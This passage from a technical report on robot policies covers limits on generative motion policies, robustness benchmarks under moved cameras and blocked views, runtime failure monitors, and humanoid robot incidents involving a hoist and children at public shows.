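where $p_i$ is the probability that the policy generates an action in group $i$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Their full theorem needs the limit $L$ only for typical noise and subtracts the probability of drawing anything more extreme. If the limit applies everywhere, there is nothing to subtract.

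With two equally likely groups, each $p_i$ is $(1-H)/2$. Substituting this makes the separate $H$ terms cancel, and the inequality rearranges to

$$H \ge 2\,\Phi(W/L) - 1$$

A policy that outputs $L$ times the noise $z$ hits the island when $Lz$ is between $-W$ and $W$. That means $z$ is between $-W/L$ and $W/L$, which has probability exactly $2\Phi(W/L) - 1$. No other policy with the same limit and two equally likely sides can hit the island less often.

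For the kitchen island, $W$ is 0.5 m, half the width of the forbidden zone. If the output changes by at most 2.5 m per unit of noise, $W/L$ is 0.2 and at least 15.9% of the motions are invalid. If it can change by up to 25 m per unit, $W/L$ is 0.02 and the minimum invalid share is 1.6%. The two-step policy above has a maximum slope of 1, so its minimum is 38%, and its actual invalid share is 42%. With four steps, the maximum slope is 11, the minimum is 3.6% and the actual share is 4.0%.

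A smoother policy is therefore worse in this respect. The minimum also rises with the number of groups. At a ratio of 0.02, it is 2.5% for four equally likely groups and 3.5% for ten.

But a positive probability can be very small. When $W/L$ is small, the minimum is about $0.8\,W/L$, so a policy that is ten times steeper can produce a tenth as many invalid motions. Because the theorem doesn't limit how steep a policy can be, it doesn't show that any particular robot often fails this way. Whether a small share is acceptable depends on how often the robot faces such a choice. At 1.6% per choice, the chance of at least one invalid motion in 100 independent choices is 80%.

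Soh and Lim tested the theory on small flow-matching and diffusion models that generated points on a plane. Safe points lay in horizontal strips separated by forbidden gaps, and all the training examples were safe. They drew a million points from each trained model. The share of invalid points increased roughly linearly with the number of strips and also grew with their estimate of $W/L$. These simulations support the mathematics, but they can't show how often a real robot faces such a choice.

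### Whether trained policies keep both options

The same argument already existed for image generators and other generative models. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) proved that a network that transforms noise in one pass must be very steep to reproduce well-separated groups. Diffusion models didn't have this limitation in their experiments. But *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) reports that some of the 100 million samples from a diffusion model trained on simple one-dimensional data fell between neighbouring groups, where there was no training data. Both results can hold if a diffusion model's many small steps combine into a very steep function, which would make the share of invalid samples small but not zero.

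Many robot policies may avoid motions that fall between two safe ones simply because they generate only one of the safe options. Pan and colleagues generated many motions from flow policies in situations that seemed to offer a clear choice. In one, the robot could push a T-shaped block equally well from the left or the right, but every generated motion went to the same side. In two other tasks, the motions didn't form distinct groups either.

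Pan and colleagues then had the robot carry out the average of 64 generated motions. This average should fail badly if some of the motions go left and others go right. The success rate fell only from 97% to 95% on the block task, from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task, and from 80% to 76% on hanging a tool.

Datres and colleagues found few real choices in standard simulated robot benchmarks, and policies trained on the plain average remained competitive there. But they found the problem in navigation tasks designed to have several solutions and in a physical robot task with two solutions. Their proof shows the same trade-off as Soh and Lim's. To cover many separate options, a policy must either change very sharply with the noise or generate some motions between them.

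Good benchmark results therefore don't show that a policy has overcome the barrier, since the benchmark may not have tested for that barrier. Still, Soh and Lim's result seems less worrying for a policy that reliably picks one good route.

Short moves can also avoid the problem for a while. When the robot is 3 m from the island, moving 2 cm left, right or straight ahead is safe, so the safe actions form a single group. Soh and Lim acknowledge this, but point out that the safe actions split into separate groups again when the policy generates a longer chunk of motion. Even with short moves, going straight ahead may lead to a dead end. Carrying out only the beginning of each chunk, as π0.7 does, lets the robot commit to one side later.

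### Choosing a side before generating the motion

A policy that always goes left avoids motions that fall between left and right. But it has no alternative when something blocks the left side or a joint limit rules out the only arm position it has kept. To keep both options, Soh and Lim suggest a hybrid policy that first makes a discrete choice, such as left or right, and then generates a continuous motion for that choice. This policy's output can jump from one side to the other, so the proof no longer applies.

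*VFP* (Zhai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy of this type. One network draws a random code that depends on the scene, and a second uses the code to select one of several smaller flow networks, called experts. Only the selected expert generates the motion. The paper compares VFP with an ordinary flow-matching policy (FlowPolicy) and a diffusion policy.

| | FlowPolicy | Diffusion policy | VFP |
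|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per generated motion | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Avoiding obstacles, simulated | 2% | 89% | 91% |
| Avoiding obstacles, real robot | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Nesting two cups, real robot | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Placing tubes in a bucket, real robot | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average computing time in simulation | 17.7 ms | 87.7 ms | 18.7 ms |

FlowPolicy often drove straight into the obstacles. In the cup task, where either cup can go on top, both hands rose to similar heights and moved toward the middle, and the cups collided or fell. Because FlowPolicy takes only one step, these failures look like the averaging described above rather than a thin seam. The diffusion policy did almost as well as VFP in the simulation without choosing an expert. The clearest benefit of the hybrid design here is speed, since it reached about the same success rate as the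 diffusion policy in roughly a fifth of the time. Ten trials per task are too few to show that it is also better on real robots.

The experts themselves seem to help. Zhai and colleagues compared them with a single network of similar size and found that the experts improved results by around 26% on the benchmark that includes obstacle avoidance. Too many experts made training unstable and performance worse, probably because the network that selects experts could no longer assign them well.

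A policy with discrete outputs can still combine incompatible motions if it makes many small choices independently. For example, a policy that predicts all the bins of a chunk at once, using discrete bins like OpenVLA's, could choose left for one moment and right for the next. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on simulated household tasks. A policy that chose every bin independently in one pass succeeded 27.1% of the time. Guidance, a technique that strengthens the observation's influence on the prediction, raised this to 49.2%. Refining the bins together over several steps gave 53.9%, about the same as continuous flow matching at 52.7%. These are success rates for whole tasks, so they don't show how many of the failures came from incompatible choices.

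Making a single choice for the whole motion avoids such combinations, but the result then depends on that choice. *VQActFlow* (2026) notes that earlier discrete policies commit to an option in a single prediction. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) describes a model that selects one group of likely accelerations and then calculates a number from it, which avoids averaging braking with speeding up. However, ignoring the other groups also adds an approximation error.

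Engineers can also control the policy's starting noise instead of its output. *MOSS* (2026) describes a policy that draws this noise from a different distribution for each option, so it rarely starts near the seam. Across six simulated and three real tasks, it produced the requested option up to 100% of the time. It could also produce an option more than 90% of the time when that option made up only 10% of the training examples. Because the distributions can still overlap slightly, this should make invalid motions rarer without ruling them out.

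### Contact tasks leave little room for error

A policy can also generate invalid motions when the safe actions form a single, very thin group. Soh and Lim call this the precision barrier and illustrate it with a robot grasping a mug from the side. Seven numbers describe the grasp, but the robot can freely choose only the angle from which it approaches and the height at which it grips. Everything else, such as the hand's tilt and its distance from the mug, has to be almost exactly right.

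The safe grasps therefore form a two-dimensional surface, thickened slightly by the permitted error, in a seven-dimensional space. Halving the permitted error makes this safe region half as thick in five directions, which shrinks its volume by a factor of about $2^5 = 32$. To succeed as often as before, the policy has to generate motions about 32 times as densely within the smaller region.

It can do this by collapsing the noise, squeezing a large region of it into a tiny range of motions, or by folding the noise, so that many separate regions lead to the same motions. If it does neither enough, it will hallucinate. In theory, a flow-matching policy never turns two different noise values into the same motion, so it can't fold the noise and has to collapse it.

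Squeezing the noise over many steps is easier than doing it all at once, because each step has to squeeze it less. If each step can shrink the noise in any direction by at most half, making the mug's tolerance 128 times tighter raises the minimum number of steps by five. When Soh and Lim tightened the tolerance in a simulation of the mug, the share of invalid motions rose sharply for both flow matching and diffusion.

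Experiments by Pan and colleagues support the same conclusion. Across 28 benchmarks, policies that generate motions from noise clearly beat plain averaging on only a few tasks, mainly ones that need high precision. The researchers attributed the advantage to refining the output over several steps and adding noise during training. A policy that takes just two steps performed as well as flow matching. In one comparison, flow matching succeeded 78% of the time and plain averaging 58%. When the researchers recorded new examples from a policy that always made the same choice, leaving no different options to average, flow matching still led by 72% to 64%.

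Soh and Lim suggest that a low-level controller or touch sensing could make up for some of the policy's imprecision by moving an almost correct action onto the surface of valid ones. The force routines described earlier do something similar when they keep a sliding fingertip pressed against a surface.

### Long tasks multiply the risk

A plan can fail even if every motion in it is physically valid, for example because the robot ends up in the wrong place. Soh and Lim call a plan that breaks a constraint or misses its goal a plan hallucination. If each of $T$ decisions has at most a $\gamma$ probability of being valid and keeping the goal within reach, the whole plan succeeds with probability at most $\gamma^T$. They call this the horizon barrier. If $\gamma$ is 99%, a plan with 100 decisions succeeds at most 37% of the time.

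Longer chunks mean fewer decisions, but each one is harder to get right because more of the motion has to be valid before the robot checks its sensors again. The best length is somewhere in between and depends on the task.

Generating many plans and carrying out the first one that passes a check may not help much. Suppose a plan needs 50 correct decisions, each with a 90% chance of being correct, so only about 0.5% of plans are valid. Suppose also that the checker accepts every valid plan and 1% of invalid ones. Out of 10,000 plans, it would accept about 50 valid plans and 100 invalid ones, so about two thirds of the plans the robot carries out would be invalid. Generating more plans from the same policy doesn't change this ratio.

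Soh and Lim recommend using the checks to change which plans the policy generates next. If checking a partial plan shows that the left side is blocked, the planner can discard every plan that starts by going left. When each round of checks multiplies the share of valid plans by a constant factor, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the plan's length instead of exponentially. The robot can also break a long task into parts and plan again after each one. All these calculations use the best chance of success available at each stage, but a real robot's small errors can carry it into situations where its chances are lower.

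## Robot policies tested with moved cameras, blocked views and new starting positions

A robot policy learns from recordings in which the camera positions, the arm's starting posture and the layout of objects vary little. In use, someone may bump a camera, a box may block part of the view, or the arm may start from wherever the last job left it. Researchers have mostly tested these distribution shifts in simulation, where they can change one condition at a time and repeat a task thousands of times.

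### What a high LIBERO score measures

Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The usual version has 40 tasks in four groups: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. A typical instruction is to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. The Long tasks require several such actions in sequence. Current models score near the maximum. The six released models that Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* succeeded in 96.5% to 98.1% of attempts.

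However, the test resembles the training data very closely. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each test task has the same instruction, scene, objects and goal as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts that are hard to see. A policy can therefore score well by repeating a memorised motion.

To test whether policies do this, Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further. OpenVLA and π0, an early flow-matching VLA from Physical Intelligence, failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. Changing the instruction to "xxx" made almost no difference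 to the motion.

A limit on speed or force wouldn't necessarily stop these failures, because the arm makes a normal reach to the wrong place.

### Moved cameras and new starting poses

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven conditions: the position of the external camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the object layout. Their benchmark contains 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for three of their models and for the six newer ones that Wang and colleagues ran on the same benchmark.

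| Model | Tested by | Original tasks | Camera moved | New starting pose | New lighting | New object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Fei and colleagues | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 28.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 68.9 |
| π0.5 | Wang and colleagues | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 86.5 |
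| GR00T-N1.7 | Wang and colleagues | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 74.9 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | Wang and colleagues | 97.9 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 93.7 | 79.2 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Wang and colleagues | 98.1 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 94.5 | 75.9 |
| FastWAM | Wang and colleagues | 96.6 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 79.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | Wang and colleagues | 97.6 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 98.5 | 84.0 |

The six newer models averaged 95.4% under new lighting, but only 58.3% with a moved camera and 60.4% from new starting poses. Unlike new lighting, a moved camera changes which point in the image corresponds to which point on the table. Some LIBERO-Plus variants turn the camera by 2 to 10 degrees. A 10-degree turn shifts the apparent position of an object 1 m away by about 18 cm, and a policy that still relied on the old geometry would reach that far to one side.

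A wrist camera helps because it stays in the same place relative to the gripper. After the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA, succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a version without the wrist camera.

Scores on the original tasks don't predict which model copes best with changed conditions. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest score on those tasks but the lowest of the six newer models when the camera moved. The exact figures also depend heavily on the setup. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists 13.8% for π0 with a moved camera and 61.0% for a rerun of the same model. It lists 16.4% for FastWAM on this test, while Wang and colleagues measured 44.7%. All these results show a weakness to camera changes, but differences of a few points are a poor basis for ranking the models.

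*ΔWAM* introduces a world action model trained with extra weight on the parts of the predicted future that depend on the robot's actions. Its success rate was 96.2% from new starting poses, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a new object layout. On a separate set of two-armed tasks, its success rate with a moved camera was 19.1%.

Reworded instructions seemed less of a problem in Fei and colleagues' tests, partly because models tended to ignore the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks with no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, models tended to carry out the original task, and success fell almost to zero. Some newer models do depend on the wording, sometimes too much. When Wang and colleagues paraphrased the instructions without changing their meaning, FastWAM's success rate fell from 96.6%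 to 51.2%.

### Blocked, missing and delayed views

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports tests of six models in about 196,000 simulated episodes in which researchers altered the camera images while the robot was working. Hiding some or all of the target object made little difference, with success rates between 81% and 93%. Hiding the gripper or the places where it touched things reduced success much more, to between 16% and 72%. This suggests that the models often reach for a remembered location and use the image mainly to guide the gripper.

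Another test supports this explanation. When the researchers moved the target a short way and put a different object in its usual place, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, and π0.5's fell from 97% to 22%. Adding an object that looked like the target had little effect.

The models also did badly when an image was missing or out of date. With only one of the two cameras working, success averaged between 10% and 29%. When one camera's images were delayed, frozen or replayed from earlier, success averaged between 17% and 35%, even though the other camera's images were current. A delayed image looks normal, so it is hard to detect, and the arm acts on a position it has already left.

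The researchers repeated some of the tests on a real Franka arm with π0.5 and LaWAM, a world action model. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded.

| Task and model | Normal | External camera blacked out | Target hidden from external camera | Other object in target's place | External camera delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, π0.5 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pick and place, LaWAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
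| Move a box, π0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Move a box, LaWAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The delay was one replanning cycle, the time between one chunk of motion and the next. It made most pick-and-place attempts fail, because that task takes several well-timed stages, but π0.5 could still push a box across the table. Hiding the target hurt performance more on the real arm than in most of the simulated tests, even though the target was still visible in the wrist camera's images.

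### Searching for the worst conditions

Random changes can easily miss the conditions in which a policy does worst, so *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used a search algorithm to look for them. In each of 50 rounds, the algorithm tried ten variations, kept the most damaging, and generated new ones similar to them. Separate searches varied the rotation of an object, the position and strength of a light, and the place on the table where an ordinary image such as a barcode appeared.

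On the Long tasks, OpenVLA failed 46.3% of the time under normal conditions and 52% to 77% of the time under random variations. The worst variations found by the search raised the failure rate to 98% for rotated objects, 89% for lighting and 90% for the images on the table. Across all four groups of tasks, π0.5 normally failed 4% of the time. Random rotations raised this to 35% and the worst rotations to 86%, while the worst lighting raised it only to 12%.

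The search deliberately looks for failures, so these figures don't estimate how often a robot would fail in a kitchen. The worst cases are also quite specific. When Liu and colleagues sampled rotations from a range ten times as wide around the worst ones, π0.5's failure rate on the Spatial tasks fell from 98% to 18%. Some rotations, such as a cup lying on its side, may also make the task harder. But the search shows that a policy with a good average success rate can still fail nearly every time in particular arrangements.

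A low success rate also doesn't show how the robot failed. Wang and colleagues caution that their scores don't account for how severe collisions are or whether people are nearby. Many failures are probably harmless misses, but under the changed conditions Liu and colleagues often saw a real arm jerk and oscillate, which could hurt someone or damage the surroundings.

### Small errors in the motion

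The changes described so far all affect the policy's inputs. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) also disturbed its outputs, as a worn motor or a badly calibrated joint might. They tested 17 disturbances on LIBERO, each affecting the actions, images, surroundings or instructions.

Disturbing the actions generally reduced π0's success the most. The model succeeded 96.0% of the time without disturbances, but on average about 81% of the time with disturbed instructions, 75% with disturbed surroundings, 63% with disturbed images and 44% with disturbed actions. The effects of individual disturbances varied a lot. Dead pixels in the images reduced success to 20.8%, lower than any of the action errors did, while motion blur hardly mattered.

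Small action errors had a large effect. Noise of 0.05 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, or 2.5% of the full range, cut π0's success to 52.4%, and noise of 0.1 made it fail completely. On the arm described earlier, whose range was ±0.05 m per step, an error of 0.05 is 2.5 mm per step. If the error were always in the same direction and the policy never corrected it, the arm would be off by 25 cm after 100 steps.

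The policy receives new images and can correct some of the drift, but the drift also changes the images. In the demonstrations, a skilled person moves the gripper smoothly to the cup, so there may be no example of a gripper 4 cm too far left with its fingers touching the rim. The policy is therefore more likely to make another mistake in that position, which takes it further from anything in its training data.

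This is the problem of compounding error, and a simple calculation shows how bad it can get. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in familiar states, and a task has $T$ steps. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. A mistake at step $t$ then spoils up to $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

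$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}\le \varepsilon T^2$$

With corrective data, the number can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T$ instead. To collect such data, engineers let the policy control the robot and have an expert show the right move in the states it reaches. They then train the policy again with these examples of how to recover. The improvement depends on the policy keeping its low error rate in the states it reaches, and on mistakes being quick to repair.

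For an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, $\varepsilon T$ is 1, so the robot would take about one wrong step, or about five if each mistake took five steps to repair. But $\varepsilon T^2$ is 100, which allows all 100 steps to be wrong, so every policy meets that bound. The sum before simplification gives a tighter bound of 50.5 wrong steps. A robot that has exactly a 1% chance of leaving the familiar states at each step, and never returns, spends an average of 37 steps outside them.

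Real policies often recover from errors, so they usually do better than the worst case. But *LIBERO-VPro* gives a clear example of errors building up in LingBot-VA, a world action model that predicts future camera images. When the researchers gave it a real first image and then only its own predictions, its average success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8%, and its success rate on the Long tasks fell from 98% to 22%. Small errors in each predicted image became part of the input for the next one.

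### How far robust training helps

Training on more varied conditions can work very well for the conditions it covers. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes and used them to train OpenVLA-OFT further. The success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses.

Models designed for different camera positions show similar gains. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that unfamiliar camera positions lowered π0.5's score by 16.0 percentage points in simulation, but lowered the score of a model built to handle different camera setups by only 0.8. On real robots, the benefit varies with the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes training a policy to produce consistent motions from different views of a scene. With cameras in new positions,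 this method placed headphones on a stand in 14 of 30 attempts, compared with 5 of 30 for ordinary training on several views. It succeeded in all 30 attempts with a laptop lid. The headphones are thin and need precise alignment, and their distance is hard to judge from a new angle.

Engineers can also train a policy on the worst cases a search finds. When Liu and colleagues did this with π0.5, its worst-case failure rate fell from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotated objects and from 45.5% to 24.3% for images on the table. Its failure rate under normal conditions rose only from 4% to 5%.

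Gains against one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another. Guo and colleagues tested BYOVLA, a method that finds distracting parts of an image and paints over them. It improved π0's success under image disturbances by 4.0 points on average but made no measurable difference under other kinds. Training π0 on randomly selected input disturbances didn't help overall, because gains on some image errors came with losses elsewhere.

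The paper's own method, RobustVLA, raised average success across the 17 disturbances from 62.6% to 76.6%. During training, it repeatedly selects the input disturbance that currently does the most harm and adds the action error that the policy handles worst. Most of the improvement was in handling input disturbances. Success with dead pixels, for example, rose from 20.8% to 93.8%, but success under random noise in the actions rose only from 31.4% to 36.0%.

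Training on one kind of disturbance also helped somewhat with the other. Training only on action errors raised success with dead pixels from 20.8% to 40.8%, and training only on input disturbances raised success under a constant action error from 23.0% to 37.0%. This is probably because both kinds of disturbance take the arm off its usual path, so learning to return to that path helps in either case.

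Guo and colleagues also compared RobustVLA with giving π0 more demonstrations, using a real arm that had to pick up a bowl. Without disturbances, π0 always succeeded, even with 25 demonstrations. With disturbances, it succeeded 37.5% of the time with 25 demonstrations, 60.0% with 50 and 65.0% with 100, while RobustVLA succeeded 92.5% of the time with 25. More demonstrations evidently helped, but those recorded under good conditions contain few situations where the robot needs to recover.

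### Whether a policy can tell that it is failing

No training set covers every condition, so it would help if a robot could stop when its policy was about to fail. The policy's own confidence is one possible warning. OpenVLA assigns a probability to each of its 256 bins, which shows how strongly it ranks one motion above another. But these probabilities don't measure how likely the task is to succeed. The model might split its probability between two neighbouring bins that would both work, or put 99% on reaching for where the bottle used to be.

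A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Attempts are grouped by stated confidence, and the gaps between each group's average confidence and success rate are averaged, weighted by group size. An error that is small under normal conditions may grow when conditions change. Suppose π0.5 reported 97% confidence on every attempt. That would be close to its 96.5% success rate on the original LIBERO tasks, but about 26 points too high with a moved camera, where it succeeded 70.6% of the time.

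A runtime monitor can look for other signs of trouble. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested whether OpenVLA's internal activity changes before it fails. Mahato and Ren ran a version trained for long LIBERO tasks 20 times on each of five tasks, then repeated the runs from the same starts with a black rectangle over part of the camera image. Success fell from 57% to 17%.

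Mahato and Ren recorded the activity at one point inside the network at every step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that scores each step, to distinguish steps shortly before a failure from the others. They marked the failure at the moment when the gripper closed near the wrong object, the arm dropped something or progress stalled. If none of these happened, they used the moment when time ran out. They tested whether the probe gave higher scores to the 15 steps before that moment.

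They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly selected step from shortly before a failure scores higher than a randomly selected other step. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best probe reached 0.972.

For comparison, Mahato and Ren made small random changes to the image and measured how much OpenVLA's motions varied. As a predictor of failure, this variation scored only 0.496. The motions therefore varied no more before a failure than at other times, and a monitor that relied on this variation would have missed the problem.

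### False alarms and unfamiliar shifts

Even with an AUROC of 0.972, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong, because steps shortly before a failure are rare. Suppose an episode has 500 steps, of which 15 come shortly before a failure. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor can be set to catch about 85% of those 15 steps while wrongly flagging 5% of the other 485. It would then flag about 13 steps correctly and 24 wrongly, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

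The area under the precision-recall curve takes this rarity into account. Precision is the share of flagged steps that come before a failure, and recall is the share of steps before a failure that the monitor flags. The area averages precision over all levels of recall, and guessing gives a value equal to the share of steps that come before a failure. The probe's area was 0.352, far better than the 0.03 that guessing would give in the example above, but many of the flagged steps would still be false alarms.

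Mahato and Ren also set a threshold that flagged the highest 5% of scores in episodes with normal images. At that threshold, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed 43 of its 100 episodes with normal images. But 332 warnings per 100 episodes is several times the number of failures, and a robot that stopped at each warning would keep interrupting work that was going well.

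The probe was also less accurate on a type of shift missing from its training data. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image slightly instead of covering part of it, the AUROC was 0.689 and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.062. Assuming the same bell curves and the same 5% of wrongly flagged steps, the monitor would catch about 17% of the steps before a failure, or two or three out of 15. They also changed the colours, but OpenVLA didn't fail in any of those episodes, so there were no failures to detect.

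Even the high score for the covered image may be too optimistic. The training and test episodes used the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so the probe may have scored well partly by recognising familiar episodes. Mahato and Ren say their result separates past failures from other steps, and that showing it can predict new failures would require a test on independent episodes. SAFE, another monitor that uses a VLA's internal features, includes a test on tasks that were not in its training data.

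Conformal prediction is a more principled way to set the threshold. Suppose engineers record 99 successful episodes, note the monitor's highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. If the next successful episode comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. This works for any scoring method and any policy.

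This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Even a monitor that produced random scores could meet it. The guarantee also requires the new episodes to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. Mahato and Ren note that it may not hold when conditions change. A bumped camera might raise the scores in every episode, so that the robot keeps stopping, or leave them low while the arm reaches for the wrong place.

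## A humanoid that thrashed on its hoist, and limits on contact force

On 19 July 2025, Cix Liv of the robot-fighting company REK posted a video of a humanoid robot hanging from a crane. The robot flailed its arms and legs until the crane fell over. Liv later gave the cause in a post quoted by Futurism: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." A full-body policy controls the legs, waist and arms together. If Liv is right, the lack of ground contact was a much larger distribution shift than a bumped camera.

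The only evidence is the video and the operators' own account, and none of the news reports cites logs from the robot. Futurism found it unclear whether the clip was a publicity stunt, and Liv did ask viewers to make it go viral to pay for repairs. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, noted that nobody had independently verified the footage. Futurism thought the robot looked like a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, but Ngo identified it as Unitree's H1, which is about 1.8 m tall and weighs 47 kg. Ngo also mentioned an H1 that had thrashed on a crane in a Chinese factory two months earlier.

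Liv's explanation fits the usual way of starting these robots. In *trackerLabDeploy unitree*, a set of instructions for running policies on Unitree robots, the operator lowers the hoist until the feet touch the ground and only then starts the policy. The humanoid maker FFTAI tells users to wait until the robot is standing firmly. Unitree's own *unitree_rl_lab* follows the same order even for a simulated robot.

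### How a balance policy could escalate in mid-air

The reports don't identify the policy or its settings, so the mechanism described here is an inference from how similar robots work. Their policies usually output a target angle for each joint, and a joint controller turns it into a torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

This is the spring-and-damper law from the start of the report, with a target velocity of zero and no correction for gravity or friction. *SENTINEL* (2025) gives it for the G1, where the joint controller runs 200 times a second and the policy supplies new targets 50 times a second. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) gives the same law for a robot related to the H1.

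*HWC-Loco* (Lin, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a stiffness $k_p$ of 200 N·m/rad, a damping $k_d$ of 5 and a torque limit of 170 N·m for the H1's hip. If the target is 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) from the joint's position, the spring term is 200 × 0.5 = 100 N·m. A foot 0.8 m from the hip would then push with 125 newtons.

On the floor, this torque mostly moves the body because the foot is planted and carries weight, but in the air it swings the leg. A rough guess for the moment of inertia of a straight 10 kg leg is 2 kg·m². With that value, and ignoring gravity, the foot would reach about 3.3 m/s within 0.15 seconds, and the leg would overshoot its target by two thirds of the original error. The hip motor also turns the torso the other way with the same 100 N·m. The feet can brace against that reaction on the floor, but on a hoist the torso swings.

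The policy then reacts to the swing. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists typical inputs for a G1 policy: the torso's tilt and rotation speed, the joint angles and speeds, and the policy's previous output. In training, a correction usually changes these readings in the expected direction because the feet have something to push against. The H1-2 network learned from an expert policy that had trained for roughly 300 million simulated steps of walking. An episode ended if the robot's body touched something it shouldn't, and the training probably didn't include robots hanging from a crane. *Embrace Contacts* (Zhuang and Zhao, 2025) notes that earlier humanoid research generally assumed contact through the feet and hands only.

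Suppose the torso leans forward by 2 degrees. If each correction on the floor halves the lean, three corrections reduce it to a quarter of a degree. On the hoist, the torso recoils when the legs move, so a correction can make the lean larger. If each one increases it by 20%, the lean reaches about 12 degrees after ten corrections. The policy responds to a larger lean with a larger correction, which causes a larger recoil.

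Delay can make this worse. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) shows that a policy's reaction to a displaced joint works like extra stiffness in that joint. Suppose the policy adds 200 N·m/rad, but its reaction arrives 30 milliseconds late. The added torque is then based on where the joint was 30 milliseconds earlier. For every radian per second of joint speed, this creates an error of 200 × 0.03 = 6 N·m, which pushes the joint in the direction it is already moving. The controller's damping opposes the motion with only 5 N·m per radian per second, so each swing is larger than the last until the motor reaches its limit or the leg hits something. On the floor, friction and the robot's weight also resist the motion, so the same settings may cause no trouble.

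These numbers are illustrative, and a different policy might have hung quietly. But a robot can thrash without any single command looking wrong. A torque of 100 N·m is well below the hip's limit, so software that clips excessive commands would let it through. Some developers build the torque limit into the policy's scale. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), one unit of output moves a joint's target by an angle that corresponds to a quarter of the maximum torque. With the H1's hip settings, that is 0.21 radians, an ordinary adjustment for a robot on its feet. The values were in range but wrong for the moment. Checking that both feet were carrying weight before starting the policy would probably have prevented the thrashing.

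### Performing robots that struck children

In 2026, humanoids hit children at public shows, apparently without any model misjudging a value. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes a case that the South Korean news agency Yonhap reported in June. A robot demonstrating martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in northwest China, hit a kindergarten boy in the abdomen with a spinning kick after he leaned in close. He crouched in pain but was reportedly not seriously hurt. Chinese media identified the robot as a G1. Lim adds that in March a G1 had injured a child at a festival in Shanxi Province by swinging its arm during a dance.

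*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers described the robot in the June case as functioning "as intended". The boy's parents said that staff had been operating it, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), by the Russian state outlet RT en Español. The robot seems to have made the move it was supposed to make, whether the kick came from a stored routine or from somebody with a remote control. The mistake was letting a child stand within reach.

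A better balance policy might have prevented the accident on the hoist, but it wouldn't have protected the boy. He needed a barrier, a sensor that stopped the show when someone came close, or a robot that couldn't kick hard enough to hurt him. Limiting the robot's force would also reduce the harm when a policy goes wrong.

### From pain thresholds to a speed limit

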